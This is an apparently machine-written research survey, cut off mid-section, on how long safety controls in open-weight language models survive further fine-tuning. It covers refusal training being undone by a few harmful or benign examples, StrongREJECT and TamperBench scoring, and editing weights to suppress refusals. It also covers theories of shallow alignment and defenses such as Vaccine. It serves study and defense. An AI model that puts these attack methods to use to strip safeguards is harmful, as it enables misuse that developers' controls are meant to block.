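# How long a developer's content controls last once others fine-tune an open-weight model

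## What a developer controls before release, and how durability is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer, the organisation that trains and releases it, shapes what the model produces in two main ways before release. The developer chooses the text the model learns from and trains it to favour some answers over others. Anyone who downloads the weights can then train the model further, which may weaken the developer's controls. Durability is how much of a control's effect remains after a stated amount of this further training. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the model themselves, which means training the finished model on a comparatively small dataset, and then testing it again.

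### Weights and release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Its weights are the numbers in that function, often billions of them, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access to models. At one end are models that only the company can use. The next level is chatbots and programming interfaces, where every request passes through the provider, followed by open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which people can run on their own computers. Most open-weight models are not strictly open source because the developer withholds the training code and data, so outsiders usually can't inspect the data to see what the developer filtered out.

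A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own machines, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and ready to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot undo a release this way with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a file down, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

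The developer also can no longer observe deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A company that runs its own model can use a separate filter to screen requests and answers, but someone running downloaded weights can leave the filter out. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such filters as trivial to disable. The developer can therefore rely only on the controls it trained into the weights.

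### Pretraining, fine-tuning and preferences

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives text split into words and pieces of words (tokens) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, so developers apply data filtering here, removing chosen material from the corpus so that the model never learns from it.

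After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by applying the same next-token training to a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning usually follows. It uses comparisons between responses, partly because people find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

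The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After supervised fine-tuning, the developer has the model produce pairs of answers and asks people to choose between them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, is now common and simple enough to work through with numbers.

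Take a prompt with two answers, and let a human or another model mark one as preferred (the winner, *w*) and the other as dispreferred (the loser, *l*). Keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Then adjust the weights of the model in training so as to lower this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\right)$$

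Here ρ_w is the winner's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the frozen copy, and ρ_l is the same ratio for the loser. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the prompt calls for a one-word answer, the rater prefers "No" to "Yes", the frozen model gives "No" a probability of 20% and "Yes" 40%, and β is 0.5. Both fractions start at 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some updates, the model gives "No" 40% and "Yes" 20%. The fractions are now 2 and 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.69, σ of that is 0.67, and the loss has fallen to 0.41. DPO also weights each pair's update by how badly the model still orders the pair, so this pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

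The formula rewards only a wider gap between the two answers, so training may not raise the probability of the preferred answer, although that is the intention. If "No" falls to 10% and "Yes" to 5%, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.125. One is still four times the other, so the loss is again 0.41. But 85% of the probability is now on answers that nobody rated, up from 40% at the start.

A developer's own preference tuning can weaken a model's refusals before anyone else fine-tunes it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used preference tuning to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced this effect, which they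 call likelihood displacement, to training pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs prevented it.

All these stages change the same weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable safety layer to a neutral core. The developer's changes are not locked in a separate part of the model, so a third party's training can alter any weight the developer's training altered.

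### How third parties fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), needs less. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 (the length of the shorter side of B and A) trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and share the result as an ordinary model file.

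Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in experiments that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learns less efficiently once the dataset exceeds what the adapter can hold. LoRA is therefore probably a fair stand-in for full fine-tuning in durability tests where a little data is enough to undo a control. If undoing the control requires teaching the model a whole missing subject, a test that uses only a small adapter could make the control look stronger than it is.

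Benign and adversarial fine-tuning differ in intent, though they can use the same algorithm. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to undo a control. Benign fine-tuning has some other purpose, such as adapting a model to a hospital's style of notes, but it may still damage the control. Tse and colleagues list this among accident risks because fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets has unintentionally eroded safeguards.

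Tests for benign use measure which controls typically survive an ordinary fine-tuning job, while tests for adversarial use have to look for the most effective attack, because the worst case counts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a testing toolkit, runs 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and reports the most damaging trial that leaves the model's general ability largely intact. Such testing is still uncommon, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, although a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model depends on it.

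### Knowledge, compliance and conduct

"Control" covers several separate aims, including control over the information a model has learned and over the claims in its output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a developer may want a model to have learned about a misconception that half the population holds, but certainly does not want it to output that misconception as fact half the time.

Before release, a developer can control a model's knowledge, its compliance (which requests it will carry out) and its conduct (the tone, slant or habits that show in its answers). If a user asks how to open a particular lock without its key, a model whose training data didn't cover the subject can only guess, because its developer has controlled its knowledge. Another model may have the information but refuse to give it, because its developer has controlled its compliance. Examples of conduct include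 abusive replies and summaries of a political dispute that always favour one party.

The kind of control determines what a third party must do to undo it. A model that refuses still holds the information, so later training only has to change how it responds, which is one reason refusals are so easily lost. If the developer filtered the subject out of the training data, someone has to supply the missing material and pay for the training. Controls on conduct don't fit as clearly into either group. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering out whole fields of science gives lasting protection, while filtering to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not.

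A model may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge, or because later training, which developers call unlearning, suppressed knowledge that is still in the weights. Fine-tuning helps to tell these cases apart. If a small amount of fine-tuning on one part of a subject restores high scores on the rest of it, the model very likely had the knowledge all along.

### Recovery cost

Researchers need a number for how hard a control is to undo, and the natural one is recovery cost: the smallest fine-tuning budget at which the controlled model matches an uncontrolled model on a stated test. In symbols,

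$$R = \min \{\, b : T(F_b(C)) \geq T(U) - \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here C is the controlled model, U the uncontrolled one, and T the score on a test where higher means more of what the developer wanted to prevent. F_b(C) is the best-scoring model that anyone can make from C with budget b, and ε is a small allowance for noise. Nobody knows the best possible result in practice, so researchers try some methods and keep the strongest. The smallest budget at which they achieve recovery is therefore an upper limit on the budget needed, and a cleverer attacker might need less. If no attempt succeeds, they have shown only that those methods failed at those budgets.

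The definition doesn't specify the test, the range of budgets or the comparison model, and changing any one of them can reverse the conclusion. In the invented results below, a developer has filtered a subject out of the pretraining data, and a tester then fine-tunes the model on material about that subject. Each question on the multiple-choice exam has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

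| Model | Multiple-choice exam | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, no fine-tuning | 30% | 5% |
| Controlled, 10 million tokens | 46% | 9% |
| Controlled, 100 million tokens | 57% | 20% |
| Controlled, 300 million tokens | 61% | 31% |
| Unfiltered twin, no fine-tuning | 60% | 40% |
| Older open-weight model already in circulation | 45% | 18% |

The filtered model matched its unfiltered twin on the multiple-choice exam after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, the smallest amount tried that was enough. It never matched the twin on written answers. A tester who had stopped at 100 million tokens would have reported that the control held on both tests.

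The older model is the right baseline for measuring what release adds to the models people already have, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk. Against that baseline, the fine-tuning needed for recovery drops to 10 million tokens on one test and 100 million on the other. Researchers could also give the twin the same fine-tuning as the filtered model. If 300 million tokens took the twin to 66% on the multiple-choice exam, the filtered model, at 61%, would still be behind. That comparison shows how much of a handicap the filtering leaves, while the comparison with the untouched twin shows whether an attacker can reach a given level at all. Both are useful to know, but a single figure for "durability" doesn't show which one the researchers measured.

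Casper and colleagues note that studies measure the fine-tuning budget in tokens, training steps, compute or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. They also warn that resistance to thousands of steps can sound stronger than it is, because running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether obtaining suitable training data is a real obstacle. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune, so the same number of steps is harder to run on them than on a model that fits on one graphics card.

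### Scoring harmful answers

For controls on compliance, many studies use StrongREJECT as the test. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because earlier work on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) often counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, including gibberish. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and an automatic grader, itself a language model. The grader records whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response was, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

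$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the answer contains. If an answer complies and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25 and averaged to give a score of 0.5. The rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, instructs the grader to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which biases it towards finding harm. Its scores were still close to human ratings. Across 1,361 responses that people had rated, the grader was off by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.58 for a simple search for refusal phrases.

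The score therefore combines willingness with usefulness. Hossain and colleagues found that the untouched base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version 0.64. From the outputs, they judged that the base model was bad at following instructions, so it was probably no more cautious than the tuned one. A high score also doesn't prove expert knowledge. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a model with no grasp of advanced virology could still do well on them. A subject exam is needed to test whether filtering has kept that knowledge out of a model.

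Fine-tuning can also raise the harmfulness score while making the model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues set their search to maximise harmfulness alone, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give little useful help. The researchers therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

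Whether a defense appears to work can depend on the attacker's budget, as Hossain and colleagues found with Booster, a training method meant to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. They tuned its settings against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data, and Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version they tried scored 0.82 or more.

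## Refusal training in released chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other harms. In tests since 2023, small amounts of fine-tuning have removed most of the effect of this training, often with little damage to the model's other abilities.

### The 2023 findings

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

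Llama's rate of harmful responses was 0.3% before fine-tuning. It rose to 50% after training on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers, and to 80% after training on 50. Using 100 examples did not raise it further. The ten-example run updated the weights only five times. Ten examples also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. Ten harmless examples that trained Llama to put obedience first raised its rate from 0% to as much as 72%.

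Yang, Wang and colleagues also reported in *Shadow Alignment* (2023) that fine-tuning undid refusal training in eight open-weight models from five organisations. The fine-tuning took 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. The altered models still answered ordinary questions properly. All the training examples were single exchanges in English, but the models also complied with harmful requests in longer conversations and in other languages.

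Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on three widely used benign datasets, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. Llama's harmfulness rate rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. In every case, refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than most others. The researchers suspected that the developers' safety training had covered these subjects less well, though the pretraining text could also be the cause.

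Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data reduced harmful responses but didn't fully preserve the model's original safety. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can add refusals to every customer's job, while the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend that others add them.

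### Twenty-one models under the same tests

The 2023 studies used different models, methods and scores. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues put 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families through the same nine alterations. Most had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The set included chat models, base models (which have had only pretraining), and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had modified to resist attack.

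Six of the nine alterations fine-tune the model on harmful examples. They differ in whether they update all the weights or use LoRA, in the language of the examples, and in whether the training data include jailbreak wording. Two more are benign and fine-tune the model on book text. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representation of a request while the model runs, without changing the weights.

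The researchers set their limit on lost capability at a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score, measured on 560 of the test's questions. They also checked whether MMLU-Pro could stand in for other tests. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. But scores on a test of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro scores at all, so a model can stay within the limit without keeping the specialist skills that make biological misuse a worry.

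Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one alteration within that limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90 after the most damaging alteration and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious ones. An attacker's choice of harmful fine-tuning matters little, since the most damaging kind averaged 0.84 over all the models and the least damaging 0.76. In smaller trials on bigger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, so size gave no protection.

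The exact scores depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers with a second automatic grader, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.76 instead of 0.85. Most comparisons between models gave the same result with both graders.

Comparing chat models with their base versions gives some idea of whether the effects of refusal training survive malicious alterations. After such alterations, the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B each refused about 10% of requests. Meta's safety training no longer had a visible effect on the refusal rate, and the chat model's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing than the base model's. Some effect remained in Qwen3-4B, whose chat version refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for the base version. At 8 billion parameters, the difference was only one percentage point.

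Very small models scored lower after tampering, but mainly because their answers were worse. Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as Qwen3-8B-Base.

Two of the five defended models did somewhat better than the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TAR-trained model still refused 38% of requests after malicious alterations, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended model. The CRL-trained model did better under benign fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 against the undefended model's 0.35 (lower is better), but no better under malicious fine-tuning.

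### Losing refusals by accident

Those benign scores come from the most damaging of many trials, so they exaggerate what a typical user would see. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixed the training settings and varied the amount of data. It reused the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and measured the share of answers that a judging model classified as unsafe.

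In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama 3.1 with DPO until it complied with none of the harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and harmful compliance rose to 66.96%. With 5,000 examples it was only slightly higher, at 67.88%, so keeping the fine-tuning job small would not have preserved the refusals.

Meta's and Alibaba's released chat models also lost their refusals, but the outcome depended heavily on the method. The table shows harmful compliance alongside scores on MMLU, a general exam that is older and easier than MMLU-Pro. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

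| Model and method | Compliance before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

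Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama scoring close to chance on MMLU. A model that impaired is of little use, so its 71% compliance is weak evidence about ordinary adaptation. Even the 100-example version lost a fifth of its score, twice the proportion that TamperBench allows on its own exam. Qwen2.5 is better evidence because 100 examples raised its compliance from 7% to 64%, while its MMLU score fell by only 6% of its original value. Guo and colleagues report only compliance for the DPO-tuned Llama, so it is unclear how much general ability that model lost.

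Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 harmless examples did not weaken refusals in either released model, so a hobbyist who adapts a model this way may well preserve its refusals. Refusals weakened with more data, especially in Llama. LoRA does not give the same protection when the examples are harmful, and fine-tuning with it on such examples averaged 0.81 in TamperBench.

These losses under full fine-tuning are much larger than the 12% to 19% that Qi and colleagues found for Llama 2. The two studies used different models, but Guo and colleagues also used more aggressive training settings. Qi and colleagues had already found that departing from the recommended settings in that direction generally made such losses larger. Benign fine-tuning can therefore cause anything from no loss to a nearly complete one, even with the same kind of data.

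The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test requests. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on another 10,000 refusal examples, which raised its share of safe responses to the StrongREJECT requests from 45% to 90%. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then lowered that share to 47%. This left the model about as safe as Meta's release on StrongREJECT, but far less safe on the other test.

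### What refusals conceal

When refusals fail, the harm depends on what the model can do. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimated this for five Llama 3 models ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

Measuring that directly would take dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing such a set could itself be dangerous. The researchers multiplied two safer measurements instead:

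$$\text{effective capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam whose questions are harmless. To stop refusals from lowering this score, the researchers treated the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if its most likely response was to refuse.

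Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, but it raised the share of dangerous questions answered from under 5% for most of the original models to up to 95% for the altered ones. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it already complied far more often than the others as released.

At 95% compliance, the smallest model's accuracy would give it an effective capability of 0.52, and the largest model's would give it 0.81. With safeguards on, most models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. Someone who tested only the released versions would see little sign that the bigger models carried more risk.

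The product probably understates how fast the gap grows. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model with no knowledge of biology would score 25%, and at 95% compliance its effective capability would still be 0.24. Accuracy above chance doubles, from 30 points in the smallest model to 60 in the largest. The product may also be too high, because, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, a model could be worse at answering dangerous questions than at the harmless exam.

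Another model also graded the altered models' answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered these grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Directly editing the weights to suppress refusals, which requires no training, left the grades almost unchanged. The researchers' hardware couldn't apply this edit to the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so the results for that model come from fine-tuning alone.

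### A wrapper over unchanged abilities

One explanation for these results comes from research on much smaller models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial tasks simple enough that they could find the computation inside the model. When they fine-tuned a model to stop doing a task, the computation usually stayed in place. Fine-tuning had added a small change on top that altered the output, which they called a wrapper. A little more training on a related task brought the ability back.

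If refusal training also produces a wrapper, removing the wrapper should leave the model's knowledge intact and take far less data than teaching that knowledge would. The stable WMDP scores fit the first prediction, and the success of a few dozen examples fits the second. These results are fairly weak evidence, though, because refusal training isn't meant to erase knowledge, and a much more deeply embedded refusal could also leave exam scores unchanged.

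The idea also implies that if benign fine-tuning adds a wrapper of its own, the ability to refuse should survive underneath. Guo and colleagues found that it does. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The researchers also decoded the model's intermediate layers as if each were the last. Refusal words still rose through the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and higher.

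Someone who has accidentally damaged a model's refusals can therefore repair them with little effort, if they test for the damage. Fine-tuning refusals away can also have side effects. Dombrowski and colleagues found that answer quality dropped, so the word "wrapper" shouldn't be taken to mean that refusal training can be removed without affecting the rest of the model.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*: safety training may work mainly by changing how an answer begins. They compared the probabilities that chat models and their base versions gave to each token of harmful answers, and found that these differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that. Base models with no safety training also usually went on to refuse if the researchers started their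 answers with a refusal.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time. It goes on to refuse in 99% of cases after a refusing start and in 10% after a compliant one, so its overall refusal rate is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 97%. If fine-tuning cuts the chance of a refusing start to 20% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28%.

If fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing an answer's opening words, restoring those words should restore the refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting each answer with a short apology, without retraining the model. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusal examples, harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, almost exactly as predicted. In a version with only 256 extra examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words can't have been that model's whole problem.

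The account also implies that protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning would preserve refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a training objective designed to do this reduced the loss of refusals. With an open-weight model, this objective helps only if the third party doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

### The geometry of alignment loss

Neither explanation accounts for why harmless data should disturb refusals. A model's weights can change in billions of independent directions, and safety seems to depend on very few of them. If a model has 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random change puts on average one part in 8 million of its squared length into those directions. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems therefore ought to change the weights very little along them.

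Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it does miss them at first, and then curves towards them. They start from an approximation for small changes in the weights:

$$\text{alignment loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's aligned answers shift as the weights move in each direction. The theory requires three conditions. First, a few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F. Second, fine-tuning starts at almost a right angle to those directions. Third, the curvature of the fine-tuning objective bends the path into them.

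For a short training time *t*, the path is

$$\Delta\theta = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

where *g* is the initial gradient, the direction in which the fine-tuning loss rises fastest, and *H* describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Under the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. Under the third, the next term does contribute, so movement in those directions grows with *t*². Alignment loss depends on the square of that movement, which makes it grow at least as fast as *t*⁴. Doubling a short training run would multiply the loss by 16. If the training had headed straight for the sensitive directions, doubling it would multiply the loss by four.

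This could explain why refusals seem to hold for a few steps and then collapse. But the law is a mathematical result for the very start of training, and it assumes that the original model meets its alignment goals perfectly. It doesn't predict where the loss levels off, so the flat stretch between 100 and 5,000 examples in the DPO experiment neither supports nor contradicts it.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and computed an overlap score, which measures how much of a model's total weight change lies along those directions. Datasets that damaged safety more mostly produced higher scores with full fine-tuning, but this relationship did not hold with LoRA. The researchers did not measure the bending itself, which would take too much computation, or check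 whether the loss grew with the fourth power of training time.

They describe degradation as inevitable once the three conditions hold, and say that all the fine-tuning they tried increased harmfulness, but their figures include two exceptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either of two benign datasets. This is consistent with the mild effect that Guo and colleagues found for small LoRA jobs. If the theory is right, some ordinary fine-tuning does not meet its conditions.

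Guo and colleagues give a different geometric account. They also found that sensitivity for refusals is concentrated, with the leading directions holding 49% of the total they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training made the model about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, and benign fine-tuning then raised the sensitivity again near the output. In the last layer, it grew 11-fold for refusals and hardly at all for science questions. They think the model still detects harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts how that detection leads to a refusal.

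The sensitivity measurement uses the gradient on a set of target refusals, which is small whenever the model already gives those refusals a high probability. Low sensitivity after safety training and higher sensitivity after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect how likely refusals are at each stage. The rise in sensitivity near the output could as easily be a result of the model losing its refusals as the cause.

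They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The last layer feeds almost directly into the output, so this figure should be near 100% under any explanation. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the model. They made these swaps at the first generated token, so the result also fits the idea that refusals depend on the opening words.

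### Narrow and varied refusals

The accounts so far say little about what a developer could do differently. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a prediction about the refusal data itself. They split the effect of fine-tuning on the chance of an aligned answer into two parts. The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force comes from the model's existing habits, and it pushes against whichever state the model is in, aligned or misaligned. (A related idea, elasticity, holds that models tend to return towards their pretraining.)

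In the simplest version of their formula, which treats different tokens as unrelated, the rebound force on an aligned model is roughly

$$-p \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p) \sum_i b_i^2$$

where *p* is the chance of an aligned answer, the *a* values are the probabilities of each possible next token when the answer will be aligned, and the *b* values are the same for answers that won't be. Let *p* be 0.9, and let the misaligned answers start in ten equally likely ways, so that their squares sum to 0.1. If every refusal starts with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If refusals also start in ten equally likely ways, it is −0.09 + 0.01, or −0.08. The uniform refusals face a pull about eleven times as strong.

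Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to be safe using four sets of examples, ranging from a single fixed refusal template to answers in many styles, and then fine-tuned them again. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on less varied examples lost their safety faster, whether the later fine-tuning used harmful data or ordinary instructions. A developer could therefore slow the loss by varying the refusals it trains on, though none of the four sets prevented it.

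More refusal data may also help a little. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals complied with 60% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, compared with 86% for the one trained on 256. For Qwen2.5 the gap was smaller, at 68% against 72%.

Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training makes a behaviour faster to relearn, even after its visible effect has gone. They trained models to be safe, reversed that training until the safety score was back near its starting point, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. Models that had learned bad behaviour and then returned to normal also relearned it faster. A repaired model could pass every refusal test and still be easier to break a second time.

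These experiments cover supervised fine-tuning of base models on limited data. Whether varied refusals would last longer in a chat model tuned with DPO or RLHF is still untested.

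## Tuning methods designed to survive later training

Since 2023, researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to tune a model so that its safeguards survive further fine-tuning. A developer applies these defenses after pretraining and before release. Their inventors often reported strong protection, but much of it disappeared when other researchers repeated the attacks, varied them slightly or trained for longer.

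### Two strategies

Someone who fine-tunes a chat model for harmful use needs it to comply with harmful requests and to remain competent enough to give useful answers. A defense can try to prevent either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses into two groups on this basis. Twelve use anchoring, the paper's term for methods that aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful training proceed but aims to make it ruin the model's general ability. Some methods do a little of both.

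Anchoring and self-destruction are meant to affect two losses differently. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's average prediction error on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so it falls as the model learns to give such answers. The capability loss, L_c, is the same error on ordinary tasks. Anchoring is meant to keep L_h high throughout an attack. Self-destruction allows L_h to fall but is meant to make L_c rise as L_h falls.

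### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues found that the training objectives of all fifteen defenses fit four formulas, which they call templates. In each template, the developer searches for model weights, θ, that make the whole expression small. Each includes an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, the sum of L_c and the model's error on refusals of harmful requests. The positive numbers α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

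The first template trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here δ is a disturbance to the weights or to the model's internal states, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, and "max" picks the worst of them. An early example is Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) introduced in *Vaccine*. They had noticed that when a model's fine-tuning data contains harmful examples, its internal states for the original safety examples drift, and that more harmful data causes more drift. Vaccine therefore adds artificial drift during safety training. Each training step first finds the drift that would raise the loss most, then updates the weights with that drift in place. To a good approximation, the worst drift is

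$$\varepsilon = \rho \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal states, ‖*g*‖ is its length, and ρ is the largest drift allowed. If *g* is (3, 4), its length is 5. With ρ set to 0.1, the worst drift is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.5. The model learns to refuse despite drift of that size, but gets no practice with a drift of 0.3.

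VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) follows the same template but disturbs the model's weights. It also trains more on whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worse.

The second template tries to remove the information that harmful answers depend on:

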